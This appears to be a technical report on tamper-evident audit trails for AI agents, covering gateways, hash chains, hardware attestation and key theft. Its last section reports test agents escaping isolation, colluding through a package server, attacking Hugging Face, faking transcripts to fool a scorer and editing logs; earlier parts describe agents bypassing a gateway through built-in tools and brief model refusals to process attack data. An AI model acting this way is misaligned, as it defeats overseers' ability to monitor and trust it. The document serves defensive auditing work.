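The system consists of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, so one person could read all of it in a few days. Its benchmark still found four defects that design review had missed. In one, an undefined variable made two kinds of request fail every time. The system treated these failures as refusals, so the defect looked like strict enforcement of the rules. Another defect let an agent use the same approval twice. A small recorder is easier to check, but people have to test it against attacks as well as read it. It also relies on a programming language and an operating system that nobody could read in full.

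### Where to put the recorder

Developers can place a recorder inside the agent's process, in a gateway, in the operating system or in protected hardware. Each placement captures different events.

| Placement | What it can record | What it can miss | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | Prompts, tool calls and results | Unmarked functions and separate processes | The agent, if its tools can reach the recorder, and the operator |
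| Gateway | Calls sent through it, with their arguments | Calls that take another route | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections, whichever tool caused them | What an encrypted message contains | System administrators and anyone who takes over the kernel |
| Protected hardware | Whatever reaches the software inside | Whatever does not reach it | Nobody outside, while the protection holds |

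A recorder that runs in the agent's process is the easiest kind to install and to misconfigure. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the company's Agent Governance Toolkit as application-level software without operating-system or hardware isolation. If a developer adds the toolkit without loading any policies, it allows every action, but the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that the checks were active, such as the result of a test action that the policy should have blocked.

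The operating system offers the widest coverage on one machine. In the separation-of-duties study, attackers disguised forbidden commands, for example by using a file's short alternative name or by using a Python script to delete the file. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of 117 such commands got past the policy checks. Adding a model of the sandbox reduced this to 7.7%. In 88 valid pairs of runs with the real sandbox on and off, the sandbox stopped 45 commands that ran without it, and no command ran only with the sandbox on.

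These tests measured blocking, but a recorder that relies on the text of a command has the same limitation. It might log only that the agent ran a script, while the operating system could log which file the script deleted.

The operating system can record an encrypted connection to the payment service, but it usually can't distinguish a payment of 480 from one of 4,800. A gateway records the amount. An operator that keeps both logs can look for connections to the payment service that match no call in the gateway's log. This check would have exposed the 2,000-euro payment from the shell.

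### Agents that never consulted the gateway

An agent can bypass a gateway without any special skill. *aiAuthZ* reports end-to-end tests with two agent runtimes that had access to its gateway but also kept their built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway, so an auditor who read only the gateway's log would have found no sign of the action. The paper does not report how often this happened.

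The paper proposes three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program scans the agent's configuration files and reports a failure if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's.
2. The operator puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host's files.
3. The gateway keeps all passwords and keys. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway inserts the real ones only after it has allowed a call.

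In a trial with OpenClaw, an agent runtime, a locked-down configuration passed the scan and one with overlapping tools failed. A scan describes the configuration only when it is run, so the paper advises repeating it whenever the software changes.

The third remedy suits the purchasing agent best. A shell command could still reach the payment service, but the service would refuse to pay without the operator's credentials. This remedy doesn't cover actions that need no credentials, such as deleting a local file, so the operator should also restrict the agent's network and file access. The operator must also make sure no old copy of the payment key remains on the agent's machine.

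### Writing the record before the action

A recorder that writes after each action can crash before writing and leave no trace of what the agent did. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reverses the order. When an agent proposes an action, a policy engine tests six conditions, including that the evidence store is reachable. If any condition fails, the gateway refuses the action. Otherwise, it commits a record to the store before letting the action run. The record contains the action, its context, the party responsible, the policy version and the decision.

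Muruaga concludes that the trail is complete because no executed action lacks evidence. The argument has three premises:

1. Every action reaches its target through the gateway.
2. The gateway releases an action only after the store has saved its record.
3. Nobody can remove a record from the store.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows. The first failed in the *aiAuthZ* tests. Muruaga writes that the model cannot bypass the gateway by producing different text, but this is true only if the runtime has no other route to its tools.

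The second premise requires more than the policy engine checks, because a store can be reachable during the check and then fail before it saves anything. The gateway should wait for confirmation that the record is on disk. This means the agent stops whenever the store does, so anyone who can take the store offline can also halt payments. For a purchasing agent, stopping is usually better than paying without a record.

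For the third, Muruaga assumes that no attacker controls the policy engine, the gateway or the store. This assumption is reasonable for an operator worried about a hijacked agent, but it doesn't help the user in the payment dispute, who suspects the operator that runs all three components.

#### Permission is not effect

Even when the premises hold, the record shows only that the gateway permitted the action, which is why Abak's protocol has separate records for decisions and executions. Suppose the gateway saves its permission for the 4,800 euros and then crashes. After a restart, the record doesn't show whether the payment went out. If the gateway retries, it may pay the supplier twice; otherwise, the invoice may remain unpaid. The gateway should therefore include a unique payment identifier in the record before attempting the payment, so that it can query the service about it later. The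 outcome is unknown until the gateway receives the result, which it should write in a second record.

Microsoft's toolkit has the same limit because its log shows only what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it. In Microsoft's example, a web service reports success but returns outdated data. The log would show the action as allowed and executed, even though the agent did not achieve its goal.

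The executed action can also differ from the permitted one. By default, *aiAuthZ* returns a verdict and leaves the agent's runtime to execute the call. A compromised runtime could get permission to pay 480 and then pay 4,800, if it had the credentials. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself, so both the record and the request come from the gateway.

The separation-of-duties study found this gap by experiment. The first version of its system approved a description of an action without checking the file that would run. In two of seven tests, a file swapped in after approval deleted a decoy. The system now ties each approval to a hash of the file's bytes and checks them again just before execution. With this change, none of the seven swapped files ran.

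Muruaga's completeness argument also covers only actions that the gateway admits. An auditor will want records of refused actions too, because an agent that tries 40 times to exceed its limit needs attention even if every attempt fails.

### Records lost when several programs write at once

A gateway can send a record to the log and still lose it. The separation-of-duties system kept its log as a text file with one record per line. When the benchmark ran one action at a time, the file contained every expected record. Losses appeared when several programs wrote to the file at once:

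| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 torn lines, which contained only part of a record. Software that read the log skipped such lines without warning, so a reader would not have known that anything was missing.

If each record is lost independently at these rates, the chance that all five records of a five-record payment survive is 0.9034^5, or about 60%, with two programs writing, and 0.6868^5, or about 15%, with eight. An operator with something to hide could blame a missing R3 on this fault, just as they could blame a crash.

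Three changes together reduced the losses to zero in five repetitions at each level. A lock lets only one program write at a time. Each program writes its whole record in a single operation. It then calls fsync, which makes the operating system move the data from memory to disk before the program continues. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. A separate check should count unreadable lines.

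A hash chain needs a lock because otherwise two programs could read the same last hash and both link to it, forking the chain without any tampering. The chain might not reveal that a record never reached the file, so the gateway should also number each record before sending it to the log, so that a lost record leaves a gap in the numbers.

#### Logs that slow down as they grow

The same system checked its log before acting, for example to see whether an agent had already used an approval. At first it searched the whole file each time. In a log of 50,000 lines, finding a recent record took about 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. The author estimates that the log of a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach this size within a month or two.

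Reading the file backwards in blocks and stopping at the first match cut the time to find a recent record to 0.83 milliseconds. Finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, because the program had to read everything after it. Someone could slow the gateway by repeatedly asking about old approvals. The study recommends adding an index of record locations or splitting the log into segments.

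All these measurements come from one Windows computer, so the figures will differ on other systems. An operator should run the same test on its own gateway, with as many simultaneous agents as it expects to use, and compare the number of records sent with the number in the log.

### Proving which recorder ran

So far, the operator has been able to replace the recorder with a version that leaves out records. Haddadi (2026) notes that current defences for agents run entirely in software, where a privileged adversary such as a compromised cloud operator can bypass them silently. Signatures don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key.

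Some processors provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. Remote attestation uses this hardware to show an outsider which software is running inside. For a gateway, it works like this:

1. The publisher releases the gateway's source code and the hash of the finished build.
2. The operator starts the gateway in a TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement.
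3. The gateway creates a signing key inside the TEE and gives the hardware a hash of the matching public key.
4. The hardware puts the measurement, that hash and a random number chosen by the checker into a report, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The checker verifies the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the published hash.
6. The checker uses the gateway's public key to verify its audit records.

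The random number prevents the operator from presenting an old report. Step 3 connects the report to the records. Without this step, the operator could show a genuine report from an honest gateway while signing false records with a different key.

If the measurements in step 5 match, the operator ran the build with the published hash, but somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that build. This is another reason to keep the recorder small.

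#### EmLog: a logger in protected hardware

The idea is older than today's agents. Earlier loggers used TEEs on servers, so an attacker on the device that produced a log entry could change it before it reached the server. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) moved the protection onto small devices such as wearables. The ordinary operating system collects log messages and passes them to a program in the TEE, which tags each one with a changing key, signs them in blocks and stores them encrypted. The design requirements included remote attestation, so that a third party could check the logging program.

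EmLog handled 430 to 625 entries a second on a development board. It used about 1 MB of working memory and five times as much storage as unprotected logs. An agent's gateway would rarely need to log entries faster than that.

The design still has a gap between the event and the logger. Shepherd and colleagues do not try to protect entries produced after an attacker takes over the operating system, because that attacker can write directly to the memory where messages wait for the logger. The program in the TEE would then give false messages valid tags and signatures.

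#### TRACE: an attested record for agents

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would host TRACE, an open specification for hardware-attested records of AI agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. A TRACE record joins several claims under one signature. The example in AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) includes these fields:

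| Field | What it contains | What the checker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The type of hardware and the measurement | Compare the measurement with an approved build |
| Policy | A hash of the rules and whether the gateway enforced them | Obtain the rules and read them |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and their number | Compare the number with other parties' records |
| Build provenance | The system that built the software and a hash | Decide whether to trust that system |
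| Model | The provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Find out who supplied these values |

The model field can be weaker evidence than it looks. The example names a Claude model, which runs on a provider's servers. A gateway can't measure software on someone else's machine, so it would have to record what the provider or operator reports.

The reference implementation is an open-source gateway, AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026). The agent sends its tool calls to cMCP, which checks them inside the TEE against the policy and adds each decision to a hash chain. Before accepting calls, cMCP hashes its installed code, policy and settings and includes the hash in the hardware's report. The gateway computes this hash itself, so a modified gateway could supply the hash of the approved code. A checker must also compare the hardware's own measurement.

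A checker needs to know a recorder's settings as well as its code. In its default mode, cMCP blocks calls that the policy forbids. In advisory mode it logs the violation but forwards the call, and in silent mode it neither logs nor blocks anything. It can also run without protected hardware, but its records then carry a signature and no hardware proof. A checker should reject a record from any mode other than the one the contract specifies.

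The system is still a developer preview. According to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), the project has tested its verifiers on genuine reports from AMD and Intel hardware in commercial clouds, but not yet on reports from a third kind of security chip it supports. Siddique is an executive at OPAQUE, which would benefit if companies adopted the standard, though he also states the standard's limits plainly.

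#### What an attested record leaves open

If the hardware and its keys are sound, which the next section examines, an attested record shows that a known build of the gateway, with known rules, produced it, so the operator can't have altered the gateway to skip the limit check in R3. But the gateway can only record what reaches it. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore claimed too much when he told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that with general adoption of TRACE, people could "prove what [AI agents] actually did".

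If the operator's database outside the TEE contains a misread limit, the gateway will apply that limit and sign its approval. Siddique notes that attestation doesn't show that the policy is correct, and that cMCP's evidence currently doesn't extend beyond the gateway. The tool's response comes from a server that the hardware has not measured, so it may be false.

Attestation would be more useful for R1 if it covered the chat interface. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft on records of agent conversations, aims to provide attestation evidence of how a conversation was recorded. If the interface that received the limit ran as an attested build, an expert could run the same build, type 500 and see whether it stored 5,000. This test might reveal a bug that neither side knew about, but it wouldn't show what the user had typed, because the attestation doesn't measure the user's device.

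Attestation is also limited by time. A measurement taken at start-up describes the software as loaded, and it stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug an hour later. By default, cMCP treats an attestation as valid for 24 hours. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* says that attestation while software runs "remains largely undefined", and a working group has published a draft specification for it.

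Attestation doesn't make a log complete either. An operator can run an attested gateway that accurately records most payments and give the agent a second route for the rest. The operator can also withhold the record of an entire session. cMCP normally issues one signed record at the end of each session, so if the operator shuts the gateway down first, the checker may never receive one. Issuing a record for every call reduces this risk, and numbering the sessions would let the checker notice a missing one.

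Ruling out a second route would require the payment service's cooperation. The service could refuse any request not signed with the attested gateway's key, and it would need to check the attestation whenever the gateway started with a new key. The agent could then pay through that service only via the gateway, but an agent with a login to the company's bank could still transfer the money there.

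## What remains when the platform is compromised

A compromised platform is a host, operating system or operator account that an attacker, the agent or a dishonest insider controls. An intruder who takes over the machine running the purchasing agent's gateway can read the gateway's memory, use its keys and write to its log. How much of the audit trail survives depends mostly on what had left the machine before the takeover, and on who else was keeping records.

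### Three limits on any log

Schneier and Kelsey set out the limits of what a log can guarantee after a takeover. If the attacker gains control at time t, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. From t onwards, the machine writes whatever the attacker wants, with keys the attacker has found in its memory. No security measure can make these records trustworthy, because a checker cannot tell them from honest ones.
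2. Before t, the attacker had neither the machine nor its keys, and cannot recover what the machine had already erased or call back what it had already sent away. Only records written before t can therefore be protected.
3. The log sits on a disk that the attacker can now wipe. Cryptography can show that records are missing, but it cannot keep them on the disk.

Even detection assumes that what remains of the log eventually reaches somebody who can check it.

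The reasoning applies to one machine considered alone, but an attacker usually has to match other people's records too. An intruder who writes a false R4 for 480 euros cannot change the bank statement, which shows 4,800.

### What outside help changes

If the gateway sends each record to an off-site machine as it writes it, an attacker who wipes the gateway's disk cannot destroy the records that have already arrived. Schneier and Kelsey accept that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one should simply do this. For other machines, they advise matching the frequency of contact to the expected frequency of takeovers. An agent's gateway is almost always online, so continuous copying is probably the best protection an operator can add. The gateway's account must be able to add records to the copy but not delete them, or the attacker can use that account to delete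 the copy as well. Copying does not protect records written after the takeover, because the attacker can send false ones through the same connection.

An outside witness adds only detection, because nobody can restore a record from a hash and a count.

When the recorder runs in protected hardware, controlling the host does not by itself give an intruder control of the recorder. The intruder can still feed it false input, disconnect it or switch it off, but while the protection holds, records written after the takeover are still some evidence of what reached the recorder.

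Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines write each other's latest chain values into their own logs. An attacker would then have to rewrite the other logs as well to change one unnoticed. The operator's gateway and the payment service could exchange these values with every payment, which would give both sides an outside reference with very little overhead. The exchange would provide much less protection between two machines under the same administrator.

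### A takeover at event 1,060

Suppose the recorder writes one event a second and anchors the log after every 100 events. An attacker takes over the machine just after event 1,060, so the latest anchor covers events 1 to 1,000.

| Events | With a plain hash chain | With keys that the machine destroys after use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Anyone with the anchor can detect changes and deletions | The same |
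| 1,001 to 1,060 | The attacker can rewrite or delete them unnoticed | The attacker can delete them but cannot forge replacements |
| 1,061 onwards | The attacker decides what the records say | The same |

With a plain chain, the attacker has 40 seconds before the next anchor is due, which is plenty of time for a program to rewrite 60 records. The attacker then adds 40 false records and deposits the new root on schedule. That anchor looks like all the others, and if anyone later corrects the records, they will no longer match it.

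With Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys, the attacker finds only the key for event 1,061 and cannot compute earlier ones. If the attacker deletes events 1,031 to 1,060 and continues the log, 30 event numbers are missing. If the log stops at 1,030, the anchor due at event 1,100 never arrives, and an outsider who expects one every 100 seconds will soon notice. The attacker can blame a crash, so the outsider may not learn what happened. The tags on events 1,001 to 1,060 are less useful than an anchor in a dispute, because only the trusted machine that has the starting key can check them.

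The number of unanchored records depends on when the attacker takes over the platform. If the takeover happens at a random moment, an average of about 50 records are unanchored when the operator anchors every 100 events, and about five when it anchors every ten. If the purchasing agent's operator anchors after each payment, the exposed records belong to one payment at most.

*Agent Flight Recorder* draws the same line at the moment of takeover and names three assumptions, at least one of which must hold:

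- The anchored roots stay available and unchanged.
- Nobody has compromised the verifier's keys or any outside monitoring.
- A copy of the raw log from before the takeover exists on another machine.

If only the anchored roots survive, a verifier can detect a change to event 500 but cannot restore the original. A surviving copy gives the verifier the records themselves, up to the last one sent. Sound verifier keys achieve very little unless the verifier also has something from before the takeover to compare with the log. An operator should therefore arrange for both an anchor and a copy.

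All of this requires the investigators to know when the takeover happened. If they date it to event 2,000 instead of 1,060, they will accept 940 records that the attacker wrote, and all ten anchors from event 1,100 to event 2,000 will verify. An attacker therefore benefits from making the takeover look later than it was. Evidence of the date has to come from a source the attacker did not control, such as a network provider's records or another company's log.

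### Stolen signing keys

A stolen key lets a thief forge instructions and lets the user deny genuine ones. Suppose the user signs a limit of 5,000 euros on Monday, and on Wednesday a thief copies the user's private key. The thief can sign a new limit of 20,000 euros, and every check on that false instruction will pass. The user can also disown Monday's genuine instruction by saying that the thief signed it.

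If the operator anchored Monday's instruction on Monday, the user has to claim that the key was stolen before then. That claim is harder to make convincingly, but it may be impossible to disprove. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so even an honest owner may not know when the theft occurred. A signing scheme that replaces its private key every day and destroys the old one would prevent someone who steals the key on Wednesday from signing with Monday's key, but the user could still claim that the theft happened on Sunday.

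A key's owner can also fake a theft to disown a signature. A user who regrets a purchase could publish their own private key and report it stolen. Any signature without an earlier timestamp could then have come from anyone. The contract should hold each party responsible for signatures that an outsider timestamped before the party reported the theft. Otherwise a party would benefit from protecting its key poorly.

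The same rule protects the user when the operator loses a key. Suppose the user's best evidence is a record, signed by the operator, that gives the limit as 500. If the record had no timestamp from before a break-in at the operator, the operator could blame the intruder for it, and the user would suffer for the operator's poor security.

Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key away from the software that decides what to sign. BioFirewall, the screening system for genome-editing plans, issues a signed approval called a design passport, but the released version keeps the key in the same process as the screening program. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that such a signature shows only that nobody without access to that process altered the passport. The signed text includes a note that the passport was made with a development key, so a verifier can refuse it, though someone who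 copied the key could presumably sign a passport without the note. For real use, Ali and colleagues call for a key in dedicated hardware or a managed store, a separate signing service, a verifier that cannot sign, and a procedure for replacing and revoking keys.

A separate signing service can also help investigators if it keeps its own numbered list of everything it signed. They can then limit the search for forgeries to signatures the service made after the break-in. If an attacker has copied the key, investigators have no such list of what the attacker signed with it.

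### Attacks on protected hardware

Attestation also depends on a signing key that the manufacturer has certified and that sits inside the processor. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat the protection on Intel or AMD server processors. Each requires physical access to the machine and equipment costing about $1,000 or less. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys used to sign Intel attestation reports. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the threats their products are designed to resist.

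The value of an attested audit record now depends mainly on who can physically reach the server. A remote intruder or a hijacked agent cannot use these attacks, so attestation still helps an honest operator against both. But the user in the payment dispute suspects the operator. If the gateway runs in the operator's own building, the operator could extract the key and sign a report falsely stating that the approved gateway was running. An attested record from that building therefore gives this user little more assurance than the operator's ordinary signature.

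Running the gateway in an outside cloud company's data centre is safer, because the operator's staff cannot normally touch the server, but the user then has to trust the cloud company. Attestation reports usually do not prove where a processor is, so someone could take a key from a machine in an office and use it to sign reports for software that supposedly runs in the data centre. The contract could name the processors whose reports count, and the cloud company could confirm that it has them.

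Like any leaked key, a leaked attestation key lets an attacker forge reports that look genuine and, once the theft is known, lets the operator disown real reports from the same processor. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but revocation does not show which of the old reports are genuine. Anchoring each report when the hardware produces it at least prevents anyone from backdating a forgery.

### What is left when each part fails

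The next table assumes that the records had all the protections described so far. Each producer signs its own records, the operator chains them, an outside witness countersigns the log, and the gateway runs in attested hardware. In every row except the last, only one part has failed.

| Compromised part | Tamper-evidence | Non-repudiation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Intact if the agent cannot write to the log | The operator still answers for the agent's signature, though the statement may be false | Holds only for actions that must pass through the gateway |
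| Host, outside the protected hardware | Holds for anchored records | Signatures made with keys on the host become doubtful after the takeover; the others hold | Lost, because the intruder can open other routes or cut off the gateway |
| A producer's signing key | Intact, since the hashes need no key | Lost for that producer, except for signatures with a timestamp from before the theft | Unaffected, though false records may appear |
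| Recorder | Holds, but protects false records too | The user's and the payment service's own signatures hold | Lost from the takeover onwards |
| Keeper | Holds for anchored records | Records that survive still bind their signers | The keeper can withhold records, and the last witnessed count reveals how many |
| Attestation hardware | Holds for anchored records | Signatures made inside the hardware become deniable | Nobody can show that the approved recorder ran |
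| All of these together | Only hashes and copies already outside remain | Only outsiders' signatures and earlier timestamped ones remain | Only other parties' records can reveal a gap |

A failed recorder is probably the most dangerous for an auditor who checks only hashes and signatures, because every check still passes. A failed keeper does less damage if the producers kept copies of what they sent.

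The last row still depends on the witness and the payment service being honest. If they collude with the operator, they can invent a new history in which all the records agree, but they cannot take back signatures they have already given out. A user who kept the old countersigned checkpoint, along with R1 and its proof of inclusion, can show that they once signed a different history. Otherwise, the user's only evidence may be a bank statement.

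In the May draft of their architecture, Kuehlewind and Birkholz allow the agent's host to act as the recorder as well, and note that this introduces a risk of collusion. They offer an independent recorder and registration in a transparency log as alternative remedies, but only an independent recorder can refuse to write a limit of 5,000 when it observed 500.

### What a proof about audit records leaves out

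Some systems come with mathematical proofs, whose usefulness depends on their assumptions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that divides responsibility for an accident among several agents, including robots. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. A recorder seals each epoch of the log by signing and publishing that epoch's Merkle root.

The system gives each party a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. A party whose message alone made the difference gets 1. If two managers each approved a payment and either approval was enough, each gets 1/2.

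Du and Chen prove that tampering cannot increase the minimum responsibility of a party whose own messages all verify. The adversary may insert messages that fail verification or delete messages from sealed epochs. The system ignores the inserted messages and reports the uncertainty created by deleted ones as a range. If somebody deletes the second manager's approval, an auditor may be unable to tell whether it was ever given. The first manager's responsibility could then be anywhere from 1/2 to 1, but the minimum is still 1/2.

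The paper's guarantees rest on three stated assumptions:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| An auditor can rerun the agents and get exactly the same behaviour | Models on a provider's servers, for which reruns give only statistical support |
| The agents influence each other only through the recorded channel | Anything they exchange by another route |
| Nobody steals a signing key | A takeover of any machine that holds one |

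Du and Chen write that without key theft, "certified authorship equals conduct." A host takeover breaks this link because the intruder can sign messages in the gateway's name, which then verify and are attributed to the gateway in the audit. Another of their theorems holds that the system never finds a rule-following agent culpable, because the agent's own certified conduct must breach a duty. But someone who steals the agent's key could sign a message that breaches a duty, and the system could then find the agent culpable even though it followed the rules.

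The result about deletions covers only events in a sealed epoch. It therefore does not cover events 1,001 to 1,060, whose epoch had not yet been sealed when the takeover occurred at event 1,060.

The proof about tampering also doesn't cover insiders who misuse their own valid keys. Du and Chen show that such insiders can raise an innocent party's responsibility to 1 without forging a message, by arranging for harm to follow from something that party did. They therefore distinguish causing an outcome from being at fault for it. This distinction is sensible for the payment dispute, where the user's instruction will be a cause of the payment even if the operator misread the limit.

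The assumption about recorded channels is hard to meet. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a channel nobody had meant them to use.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a server meant to supply them with software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took part in the investigation.

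#### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. From these, the company could establish a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It could not identify the model behind the attack until OpenAI, while investigating suspicious activity on its own systems, connected that activity to the intrusion on 20 July and informed Hugging Face. With these records alone, Hugging Face could not have refuted a denial by OpenAI.

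Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while stopping the intrusion.

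The agents controlled that machine when they produced these logs, so by Schneier and Kelsey's reasoning the logs deserve little trust on their own. The logs became much stronger evidence when Hugging Face matched them with records from its own platform. The two sources were not fully independent, since the agents had also reached parts of that platform. Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs and deciphered most of the encrypted material. The figure of 17,600 therefore counts only recovered actions, and the true total may be higher.

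The action logs were also a poor guide to the agents' motives, because the same break-in was consistent with two explanations. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it.

A small part of the evidence came from an outside service. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence service automatically catalogued 544 files in two public repositories that the agents were using, and retrieved 510 of them. The service recorded the upload times itself. An attacker on the original machine cannot alter this kind of off-site copy, but the uploads span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

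#### What METR could and could not verify

METR worked mainly from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI supplied both. The last column of this table lists what might have closed each gap.

| Gap | What METR could establish | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents made a transcript show one command while another ran | At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small and obvious tests, but subtler ones may exist | A separate record of the commands that actually ran |
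| Most transcripts lacked some activity | METR had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | Numbered records, copied to another system at once |
| Transcripts gave no times for individual actions | METR estimated the times and tested its method on 20 exact ones | Timestamps from a system the agents could not reach |
| OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it | Agents probably did not alter the messages, but METR could not rule it out | A hash of the board, deposited outside by 13 July |
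| OpenAI selected the transcripts | OpenAI stated that it had redacted nothing from them, and METR noticed no redactions | A countersigned count and root hash for all transcripts |

Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach did help. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents edited some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a separate source, which the investigators never saw an agent alter. However, some agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands, so their transcripts accurately recorded a false account of what had run.

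To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it judged that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This test cannot reveal an agent that left no messages there.

The investigators were also fortunate that, in the cases METR examined, the agents tampered with transcripts to fool an automated scorer. The agents believed this scorer would read the transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up that check. An attacker who expected human investigators would probably have left much less evidence behind.

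Dating the compromise was also difficult. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first gained administrator rights over an earlier installation of the package server on 26 June. Staff looked into an alert the next day but let the test continue, and they didn't find evidence of an administrator-level compromise until 5 July. A recorder that writes one event a second would have produced 777,600 records in those nine days. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took the server offline. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement server started on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

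Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught errors in the analysis but no lies, and said it could not be confident of detecting deliberate deception. Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Even without such refusals, a model that took no part in the events is the better choice for an auditor.
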